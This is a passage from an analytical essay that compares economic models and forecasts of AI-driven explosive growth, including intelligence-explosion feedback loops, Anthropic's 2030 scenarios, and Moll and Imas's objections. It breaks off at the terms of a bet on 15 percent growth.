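If the nine objections were independent and each had the middle probability of its range, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be about 24 percent, much lower than Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. They argue that the objections are correlated, because if large numbers of AI workers turn out to be very good at solving problems, they will find ways around many bottlenecks at once, and if not, several bottlenecks will probably remain. This is a sensible reason to go above 24 percent, but how far above is a matter of judgement.

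Erdil and Besiroglu call a probability of explosive growth below 20 percent unreasonably low, given AI that can do most or all tasks. They are less clear about what their own even odds refer to. In their discussion, they give even odds of explosive growth if such AI arrives this century, but in their introduction, they give the same odds that both the AI and explosive growth will occur. Besiroglu's figures in Asterisk fit the version in the introduction. He put the chance of such AI this century at about 80 percent and the chance that it would lead to explosive growth at 65 percent, which makes 52 percent for both.

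### GATE, a simulation of the transition

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later built a model of the path to full automation and described it in the technical paper *GATE* (2025). The model has three parts:

- **AI development:** Investment in chips and research increases the supply of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
- **Automation:** More effective compute for training lets AI do more tasks, and more compute for running it provides more AI workers. Their number on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person.
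- **The wider economy:** People, AI workers and other capital produce output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to consume and invest so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The model keeps general technology constant, so its fast growth comes from accumulating AI workers and other capital and from improving AI hardware and software.

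In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and that it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. GATE's default settings imply an elasticity of about 0.6. At that value, even unlimited AI labour on 30 percent of tasks would multiply the economy's effective labour by only about 2.5. Much of the fast growth therefore comes from how quickly the planner builds and uses AI.

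The model includes three optional frictions meant to make its simulations less extreme. The first assumes that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less. The second assumes that investors are unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks. The third assumes that workers who lose their jobs to AI never find other work, so the remaining tasks hold back output as much as possible. With all three frictions, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

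In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Adding the first two frictions reduces this to about 15 percent of output, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, since full automation could capture much of the $50 trillion a year that workers earn. They also accept that investors may see something missing from the model. Either way, GATE is a poor guide to when growth will accelerate, because its simulations depend on investment that has not happened.

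GATE's creators acknowledge many omissions. The model does not distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, allow for new tasks or include the time firms take to adopt AI. It also leaves out robotics, shortages of training data and the market power of AI companies. Some omissions, such as the effect of AI research on general technology, make the model's growth too slow. Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither side is justified in being nearly certain. Their conclusion is fair because the model has large known errors in both directions, but leaving out robotics is a serious gap in any forecast of full automation.

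### Clancy's billion little bottlenecks

In the Asterisk debate, explosive growth meant at least ten times the past rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Clancy thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI able to do most or all human tasks would cause it.

Clancy began with a simple model of research, based on one by Aghion and his co-authors. Inventing new technology requires many tasks, and none can be skipped. Each year, machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. But research also gets 1 percent harder each year, so the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent. For growth to explode, machines must take over tasks much faster or take over all of them. Clancy noted that the computing power used to train AI had already risen 100-million-fold in a decade, but economic growth had not accelerated.

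Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth probably required faster or complete automation, but expected AI to provide it. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production and needed costly changes to everything around them, whereas a general AI system could take over many tasks at once. He estimated that computing power would grow from enough to automate 20 percent of tasks to enough to automate 90 percent in only a few decades.

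Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow this down. Crops take time to grow. A robot may have to learn a job at the pace of a human apprentice, because the work produces training data no faster than that. Rival advertisers may use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts. Besiroglu replied that a scarce resource can hold back the whole economy only if it is vital, has no substitute even with much better technology, and cannot be expanded about tenfold. Few single resources would meet all three conditions. But Clancy argued that different bottlenecks would hold back different industries, and that the output of industries without any would become so cheap that it counted for little in GDP.

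This is a good reply to a review that judges objections one at a time, but it is hard to test because Clancy does not estimate how much the bottlenecks would slow growth in total. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu considered anything from 25 to 75 percent reasonable.

### Hammond's objections to the method

Samuel Hammond accepts that AI will speed up growth, but in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent. He points out that models of the form *Y* = *aK* depend on a "knife edge". If the returns to capital are even slightly below one, growth eventually fades, and if they are above one, output accelerates towards infinity.

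This is true in the long run but matters less over a few decades. The fast economy in the first table has saving of 40 percent and depreciation of 10 percent. If its returns to capital were 0.9 instead of 1, output growth would start at 27 percent instead of 30 and would still be about 20 percent after capital had grown tenfold. A long boom is therefore possible with returns slightly below 1, though growth would eventually fade.

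Hammond also objects that research is getting harder. Erdil and Besiroglu already allow for this by using Bloom's estimate of 0.32, but Hammond expects that figure to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. If it did, technology could no longer make up for diminishing returns elsewhere. Nobody has measured the returns to research in an economy with billions of AI researchers, so his doubt is reasonable, though he gives little evidence for so steep a fall.

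He adds that people must eventually consume what the economy produces. If owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outstrip demand and profits would collapse. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that AI systems might own property and buy things themselves, and that military strength or energy use could grow explosively even if GDP did not. With the second reply they partly concede the point, since their forecast is about GDP.

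### Restrepo's model of growth driven by computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run when computing power can do every kind of work. The economist distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from accessory work, which need not. Energy production and logistics are possible examples of the first, and fine dining and the arts of the second. In his model machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the accessory work. Output then becomes

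*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is total computing power and *H* is the value of human work, measured by the computing power it saves. Since *H* stays roughly constant while *Q* keeps growing, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. If computing power also does scientific research, growth rises to

*g* = *g*_Q × (1 + 1/β)

where *g*_Q is the growth rate of computing power and β now measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Bloom's estimate of 0.32 for 1/β, computing power that grew by 20 percent a year would produce output growth of about 26 percent.

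Restrepo emphasises that growth in his model need not accelerate towards infinity, even when machines do all the science. But a constant rate of 30 percent a year would still count as explosive growth. His figures imply that the world's computing power grew by about 29 percent a year from 1980 to 2007 and has grown by about 50 percent a year since then. If it kept growing at such rates after machines had taken over all essential work, output would grow at least as fast.

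Restrepo's model cannot show whether this would happen, because he takes the growth of computing power as given. In Erdil and Besiroglu's models, growth can accelerate because the economy uses its output to buy more computing power. Restrepo also assumes that computers can control whatever machinery physical work requires, and he treats *Q* as a bundle of computing power and energy for such work. If the parts of that bundle have to grow together, the slowest-growing part sets the growth rate.

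## Automated research and the limits set by experiments and computing power

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates because higher output funds more research. Human researchers have improved technology since 1880 without accelerating growth. Whether AI researchers would accelerate it depends on how hard new ideas are to find and on what research requires besides thinking.

### How research effort becomes better technology

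Jones and Tonetti's equation for the growth of ideas is a version of what economists call the idea production function. The standard form comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*R*^λ*A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ measures the return to extra research effort, and it is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress in a year.

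The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is one, they add the same absolute amount each year, a shrinking percentage of the total. Jones and Tonetti's φ of −2 corresponds to a β of 3. Ideas get harder to find in AI too, since developers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

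For technology to grow steadily, research effort has to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty:

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

If λ/β is 0.32, as Bloom estimates for the US economy, research effort must grow by about 4 percent a year to sustain technology growth of 1.3 percent a year. Over 75 years, effort would increase nineteenfold while the growth rate stayed the same. Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in individual industries. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years required more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

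### When AI research speeds itself up

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a short derivation of what changes when AI does the research. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a given amount of computing power can do. Research effort is then computing power *C* multiplied by *A*. If *C* stays fixed, the growth rate of *A* is

*g* = δ*C*^λ*A*^(λ−β)

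Growth speeds up as software improves if λ/β is above one, and slows down if it is below one. The table assumes that λ is one and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| λ/β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Infinite after about 41 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Constant growth rate |
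| 0.67 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Growth fades |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He also points out that the equation ignores the time each loop takes, which he calls the generation time. If designing, training and testing each new AI system always took at least three months, progress could become extremely fast but could not reach infinity by a definite date.

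Bloom's 0.32 would put the loop far below the threshold, but AI software may be an exception. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which would put λ/β above one. Forethought measures effort by the number of human researchers, which may overstate what extra researchers achieve, because they also had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for experiments. Another difficulty, discussed in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is that a million AI researchers can't finish a project in a day if each step depends on the result of the last.

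Treating research effort as a single number also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly, because without gains in capability the tasks left to people hold research back, and without gains in efficiency the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

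Tadepalli calculates separate returns to research for capability and efficiency, and progress explodes only if both exceed one. He estimates 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress explodes in 49 percent of his simulations. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 percent mainly reflects uncertainty about that progress. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments.

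### Davidson and colleagues' network of feedback loops

A feedback loop that would fade by itself may still accelerate if other loops reinforce it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software could speed up chip design, and better chips could run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

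A simplified case with only software and hardware shows how this works. Suppose that doubling the level of either technology multiplies its own yearly improvement by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The level has doubled but the improvement has not, so the percentage growth rate falls, and each technology's growth would slow without help from the other. Now suppose that doubling either one also multiplies the other's yearly improvement by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Doubling both then multiplies each improvement by 1.74 × 1.23, or about 2.14. This is more than double, so the percentage growth rate rises.

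In this example, the exponents for each technology add up to 1.1, and the threshold is one. With more sectors, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of such exponents, which measures the feedback in the whole network, exceeds one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this condition to an AI industry and add up three effects:

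- Better AI finds better algorithms, which improve AI again.
- Better AI raises output, which pays for more training data and more computing power for training.
- Better AI raises output, which pays for more computing power to run experiments and AI researchers.

If the first effect contributed 0.6 and the other two 0.5 together, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate, although better algorithms alone would not be enough. "Output" can mean GDP or the revenue of a single AI company, and companies already spend growing revenue on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower than the software loop. These loops also depend on five more elasticities, and there is little direct evidence on one of the most important, how much GDP responds to better AI.

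Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Output becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 percent automated. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The result therefore depends on the speed of automation, as well as on the returns to research and the strength of the links between sectors. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research, so it does not forecast growth from today's conditions.

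Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who co-wrote the paper, also did the mathematical work behind Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*. The Forethought piece puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops with the highest odds rely most on physical equipment and probably take longest to complete a cycle.

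### Benjamin Jones on bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, of the weak-link model) studies how fast a research team makes progress on a fixed budget in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how easily one task can make up for another. He assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

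When machines get slightly better at tasks they already do, progress speeds up in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 20 percent of spending, making them 10 percent more productive speeds up progress by about 2 percent. The effect shrinks as the machines improve, because their share of spending falls.

The model also implies an upper limit on how much AI can speed up research. This limit follows the same formula as the gain in Jones and Tonetti's model when freed resources move to other tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited AI at half of all research tasks makes progress four times as fast as when people do everything, and unlimited AI at 90 percent of tasks makes it 100 times as fast. If tasks can't replace each other at all, progress is twice as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second.

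Even the lower figures may be too high for some fields. They assume that the team can spend what it saves on more technicians and equipment for the remaining tasks. In the model, doubling the budget immediately doubles the rate of progress. A real team could double its spending on a five-year study and still have to wait five years for the result.

### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

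AI research also depends on experiments that need chips. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and 90 percent for experiments. If researchers and experiments are strong complements, a million additional AI researchers would mostly wait for the same chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace experimental computing power with researchers, but their results were inconclusive. This is hard to measure partly because the two have grown together. Staff at the leading companies have roughly doubled or tripled each year, and the world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. We therefore can't tell from the historical trend how much progress a company would make if it had many more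 researchers but no more chips.

Evidence also suggests that some better algorithms are useful only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year for the largest AI systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this pattern continues, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms but gain little from them until companies have enough computing power to use them.

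AI researchers might need fewer experiments if they chose them better, as Coey suggests for science in general, but this is still mostly conjecture. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing it by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the labour, twice the computing power, or both.

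### A drug trial as an example

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They argue that the amount of thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people do. If a century of progress also brought a century of trend growth in income, income per person would rise about sevenfold in a decade, or 22 percent a year. But that growth would also require a century's worth of new buildings and machines. They also expect slower progress in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development.

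To develop a cancer drug, researchers have to identify a mutation, work out what the affected protein does and find a compound that blocks it. They then test the compound in cells, animals and finally people. Suppose, for illustration, that finding the compound takes three years, the cell and animal tests take two, and the human trials take seven. If AI finds the compound instantly and halves the time for cell and animal tests, development takes eight years instead of twelve. Even if AI made everything before the human trials instantaneous, development would still take seven years.

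AI could do more by choosing better compounds. If one in ten drugs entering human trials now succeeds and AI raises this to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many useful drugs. Medicine could then advance much faster even if each drug still took eight years. But researchers who needed the results of one generation of drugs to design the next would complete only three generations in 24 years, compared with two without AI.

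Regulators also add delays. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the results of its final trials came out, possibly because the US Food and Drug Administration must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If AI reduced the rest of a twelve-year process to weeks, a month's delay would become a large part of the total time.

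### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops in AI research are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. They measure AI's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Acceleration requires

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

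They estimate the return to research at one, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so each additional index point must increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

One estimate of the actual increase uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit to engineers was probably close to zero, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. This is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because human labour is only one input to research.

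The conclusion is sensitive to the other numbers, however. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that instead of a threefold improvement would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which even the present loop might reach. If research effort now grows tenfold a year, the threshold rises to about 32 percent. The 15 percent figure is therefore more useful as a guide to what companies should measure than as a dividing line.

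Cunningham and colleagues also list measures that the companies report about themselves:

- Anthropic reports that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview model did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.
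- OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

All three show people relying more on AI, but none measures how much faster the research is progressing. More lines of code don't necessarily produce better models, and a 100-fold increase may start from a tiny share. In a wider survey by METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Repeating the calculation with a twofold gain gives only about 4 percent per index point.

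### If software research speeds up and physical research does not

AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because an AI system can check its own results quickly in programming and mathematics. Software progress might then come in spurts, as the parts of training that AI could not improve began to limit overall progress.

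The effect on growth would depend on how much economic progress comes from research that needs few physical tests. US total factor productivity has grown by about 1.2 percent a year since 1950. If one-fifth of that came from such research, its contribution would be about 0.24 percentage points. If this research became ten times as productive and other research did not change, productivity growth would rise to about 3.4 percent a year. Income per person would grow by roughly 4 percent a year instead of 2, and somewhat faster if investment also rose. This would be close to Moll and Imas's baseline and far below explosive growth. The effect would shrink as software became cheaper and took a smaller share of spending.

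So far the wider economic effects appear small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. But progress on narrow tasks could still spread to others. For example, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system might discover how to learn new tasks from very few examples while trying to score higher on a test. Robots that could learn this way would need much less practice in the physical world.

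Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production is enough for much faster growth. They conclude that automating research would speed up this change but may not produce it alone. Slow physical experiments would therefore matter most before full automation, by delaying the robots it depends on.

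## Anthropic's scenarios to 2030 and the bet against 15 percent growth

If AI took over cognitive work quickly enough, growth could be very fast for a few years, even without capable robots. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a US economy in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15 percent a year. In the same month, Moll and Imas used similar economics to argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Moll has also bet $40,000 that US output per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033.

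The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the scenarios. One of the five authors is Charles Jones, whose work includes the weak-link model. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes the lead author, Anton Korinek, as an economist at Anthropic. The paper says its views are the authors' own. Anthropic benefits when people expect a lot from AI, but the paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, and anyone can check its equations. Moll and Acemoglu were among the economists who commented on a draft, though Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the company did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

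### The formula the estimates share

When AI makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI could do × share of those done with AI × cost saving per task

Acemoglu used this formula in 2024. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded using the same formula with higher numbers, and Korinek and colleagues use a version of it. The table follows MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which compares all three.

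| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic, modest | Anthropic, substantial | Anthropic, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share of income | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total gain in TFP | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
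| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

(Anthropic's model measures cost savings in logarithms, so its percentages don't multiply exactly to the totals.)

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's because they use moderately higher values for three inputs that are multiplied together. They assume that AI can do three times as many tasks, that using it is profitable for about twice as large a share of those tasks, and that it saves one and a half times as much on each.

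Aghion and Bunel's estimate, like Acemoglu's, is for AI much weaker than human-level AI. It assumes that AI affects 30 percent of the economy. AI with human-level cognitive breadth could do nearly all cognitive work, which makes up 62 percent of employment in Anthropic's model. Suppose firms used AI for all of that work and cut the cost of each task by 80 percent, a saving that Korinek and colleagues cite from a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. With the model's elasticity of 0.5, TFP would rise by about 59 percent, roughly 90 times Acemoglu's estimate. Over ten years, that would add nearly 5 percentage points to annual growth before counting any extra investment.

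### From cheaper tasks to output, wages and jobs

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do 14 percent of the tasks in the economy and that people used it in 10 percent of the cases where it could help, so AI had a part in about 1.4 percent of all work. They take the first number from data on how people use Claude. They base the second on a Census Bureau survey of firms and adjust it downwards because firms that use AI use it for only some of their work. The numbers for 2030 are assumptions.

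In the model, AI either helps a worker do a task or does the task alone. The cost saving is the same in both cases, but when AI works alone the firm needs computers instead of an employee. Automation therefore increases the demand for capital, and the additional capital raises output further. In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity rises by only 3.1 percent but GDP rises by 8.3 percent, mostly because the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than without AI.

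The model divides workers into those who do cognitive work (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) and everyone else, including builders and care assistants. AI can affect only the cognitive work. As it takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer people to do them. People in a richer country want more houses and more care, so the rest of the economy needs more workers, and wages there rise.

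Cognitive workers could all keep their jobs if their pay fell far enough, but in the model, pay falls by only half of the amount still needed each year, so firms lay people off. The unemployed have to look for work in occupations they don't know. In the extreme scenario, their search is only 4 percent as effective as that of people already in those occupations, compared with 17 percent in normal times.

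| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work involving AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
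| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, the economy in the model grows by 2 percent a year. Growth in the substantial scenario already exceeds the 4.7 percent reached in the fastest year of the dot-com boom. The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but wages for cognitive work would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

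Korinek and colleagues also had the polling firm Morning Consult ask 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do by 2030. The median answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario, and Anthropic says about 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme one. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it. Most respondents have no special knowledge of AI, so their answers do little to show which scenario is more likely.

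### Where the 15 percent comes from

Growth is fast in the extreme scenario mainly because it assumes that AI's share of all work rises from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years. The model doesn't show whether self-improving AI could cause that rise, because any effect of self-improvement is included in the assumed cost savings.

This is a level effect, so the growth lasts only while AI is spreading or getting cheaper. Half of cognitive work would still be left to automate in 2030, so growth could stay high for several more years. It would then fade unless robots started to take over physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model leaves out advances in robotics.

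In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with the same elasticity of 0.5, automating all cognitive work within ten years added at most about 8 percentage points to annual growth. The extreme scenario adds 13 points in its last year because AI spreads much faster and the capital stock expands by more than half. Some of Anthropic's reviewers thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated changes already visible in the data.

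The capital assumption deserves particular scrutiny. The model has an elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the capital stock rises when the price of renting capital rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 and test other values. For the extreme scenario in 2030, compared with an economy without AI, they find:

| Elasticity of capital supply | Capital stock | GDP | Average wage | Net return to capital |
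|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scarce capital) | +33.5% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% |
| 3 (main case) | +56.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% |
| Unlimited | +82.2% | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% |

Scarce capital lowers average growth between mid-2026 and 2030 from about 10 to about 7 percent a year. Because firms then compete for too few machines, the owners of capital collect more than the whole gain, and the average worker ends up poorer than without AI.

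Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of output, so raising it by 56 percent means adding almost two years of US output, or about $65 trillion, on top of ordinary investment. Spread over three and a half years, this is roughly half of GDP every year. Even the scarce case needs about $39 trillion. Korinek and colleagues admit that an elasticity of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors finance in a world market and companies build in a year or two.

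That defence is reasonable for a data centre but much less so for $65 trillion of capital. The model also treats all capital as one good, so it cannot represent a shortage of chips or electricity while other equipment is plentiful. As Besiroglu points out in his debate with Clancy, poorer countries catching up with richer ones have achieved double-digit growth many times, but they could buy machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere. The extreme scenario is better evidence of how much equipment 15 percent growth would need than of whether anyone could supply it.

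### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent annual growth is close to the extreme scenario. Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in that scenario. They think growth that fast needs five conditions to hold at once, and they doubt each of them.

Explosive growth would first require fast automation across the whole economy, whereas skeptics expect AI to affect growth only after "long and variable lags". Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* adds that most jobs involve physical work, and that people who predict explosive growth say little about how progress in cognitive tasks would carry over to those jobs. The best reply is that automation might not have to reach the whole economy. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI has a part in only 30 percent of work, none of it physical. Potlogea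 and Ho found growth above 20 percent with a similar share in Epoch AI's model. But both results depend on very rapid adoption and investment, so they don't answer the objection that AI will take a long time to affect growth.

People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces. Moll and Imas return to the weak-link argument, listing things that could draw spending elsewhere, including messy jobs that resist automation, "relational goods" and scarce physical inputs. Coey's point about incentives and Restrepo's model both suggest that machines could take over the weak links, but neither shows how soon, and Moll and Imas are discussing only the next 10 to 15 years. The extreme scenario is a more direct reply, because its elasticity of 0.5 already shifts spending towards work that AI cannot do, yet growth still reaches 15 percent for a time.

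The third condition is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Martin Ford argues that an economy built on mass production must decline once machines take most jobs, because workers and customers are largely the same people. The research firm Citrini made a similar argument in a widely discussed memo in February, according to Fortune (2026). Citrini imagined "ghost GDP", output counted in the national accounts that never circulates because machines buy nothing. In this scenario, firms lay off staff, the staff spend less, and the firms cut costs by replacing more people with AI.

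However, the sale of any product creates income for somebody. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn 0.5 percent more than they would have without AI, so their total buying power is about the same, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Owners of capital could spend or invest the extra money, and governments could tax it and pass it on. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income at its level without AI. A blog post on the memo, *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, similarly points out that real output rises fast in the scenario Citrini presents as a disaster.

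This reply is strong for the long run but weaker for a boom lasting a few years. Owners might save their new income while firms, seeing millions out of work, put off building new plants. Some of the output would then go unsold, and production would fall. Korinek and colleagues cannot say how likely this is, because their model leaves out both the drop in demand from layoffs and the boost to spending from building data centres.

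Moll and Imas's fourth condition is that AI causes no cyber incidents that destroy economic value, and Anthropic's model includes none. A single attack would have to be enormous to matter for long. If the economy were growing by 15 percent a year, losing 5 percent of output would set it back by about four months. Repeated attacks would do more damage, particularly if they made banks, hospitals and power companies afraid to rely on AI, because growth in these scenarios depends on rapid adoption. AI could also improve defences, so it is hard to judge whether this condition will hold.

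Finally, technology would have to improve explosively because AI automates research. Anthropic's model supports the doubt that this will happen. Research in the model still needs physical work, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in the extreme scenario than without AI. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some of the ways research speeds up automation, and more than one reviewer thought it too low. In the long run, automating all production and all research would have a much larger effect, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes a similar result by Charles Jones as an example of drawing conclusions from such models far outside the conditions economists designed them for.

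The replies suggest that Moll and Imas are too strict in saying that all five conditions must hold. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with no automation of physical work and almost no contribution from faster research in the wider economy, but only briefly and with investment that looks unattainable. Their five conditions are closer to right for growth that stays in double digits.

Moll and Imas also try to explain why so many people in AI expect such growth. They think these people extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy, and that some may be influenced by motivated reasoning or the appeal of elegant mathematics. That may be true of some forecasters, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are wrong.

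Their own baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year is at least twice the growth in Anthropic's no-AI case and close to the 5.4 percent that its substantial scenario reaches in 2030. The two papers therefore differ much less on the middle of the range than on whether the top of it should be taken seriously. Neither gives much support to the view that growth would stay on trend with very capable AI.

### The terms of the bet

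Moll and Imas write that they have put money on their view, but of the two only Moll is a party to the bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the participants agreed on X on 15 and 16 August 2026. It consists of three separate bets at odds of four to one:

| Expects fast growth | Stake | Expects no fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
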